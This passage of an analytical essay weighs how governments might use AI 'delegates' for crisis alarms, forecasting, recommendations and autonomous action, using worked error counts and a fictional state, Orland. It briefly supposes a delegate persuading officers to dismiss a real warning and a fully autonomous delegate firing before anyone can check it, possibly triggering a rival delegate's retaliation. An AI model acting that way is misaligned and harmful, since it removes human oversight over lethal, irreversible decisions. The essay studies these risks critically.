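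A government could also use a delegate only to question alarms from its existing system. The delegate then couldn't raise false alarms itself, and it might have spotted the training scenario that caused the 1979 false alarm. It could still persuade officers to dismiss a real warning, so they would need to know how often it did that in tests.

Given the tournament results, a delegate has the best chance of removing human errors in forecasting. A government can also test its forecasting at little risk by having the delegate and its own analysts answer the same questions for a year, without acting on the delegate's forecasts. The results would show how well the delegate handles ordinary questions, but probably not how well it predicts surprise attacks, since there might be none that year.

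A recommendation removes a human error only if the leader accepts it. In the running example, the delegate prevented 60 of the officials' 100 errors. If leaders rejected half of those corrections, 70 human errors would remain. Even if colleagues missed only 20% of them, 14 would get through, and the delegate could then add no more than 12 new errors before it did more harm than good. Recommendations also depend on forecasting what each move would cause, and forecasts of that kind have the weakest evidence behind them. Describing the likely results of several moves, and how unsure the delegate is of each, would be safer than naming a single best move.

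A full delegate that acts before anyone can check it has a catch rate of zero. In the example, it would act on all 60 of its errors, three times as many as the officials let through. To match them, it would have to make no more than 20 errors for every 100 that people make. If it fired within seconds at a rival with a similar delegate, the rival's delegate might make the same mistake and fire back just as quickly.

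The comparison changes if people wouldn't have time to check either. When a missile is seconds from a ship, a human crew would act on all 100 of its errors, so a machine that makes 60 is better. This is the best argument for letting machines act, and it applies to some defensive weapons. It is much weaker for a border crisis, where governments usually have hours to talk. A government also shouldn't count time pressure that its own delegate created. If Orland's officers have only seconds to decide because Orland bought a system that acts in seconds, Orland should compare the system with officers who have the hours they had before.
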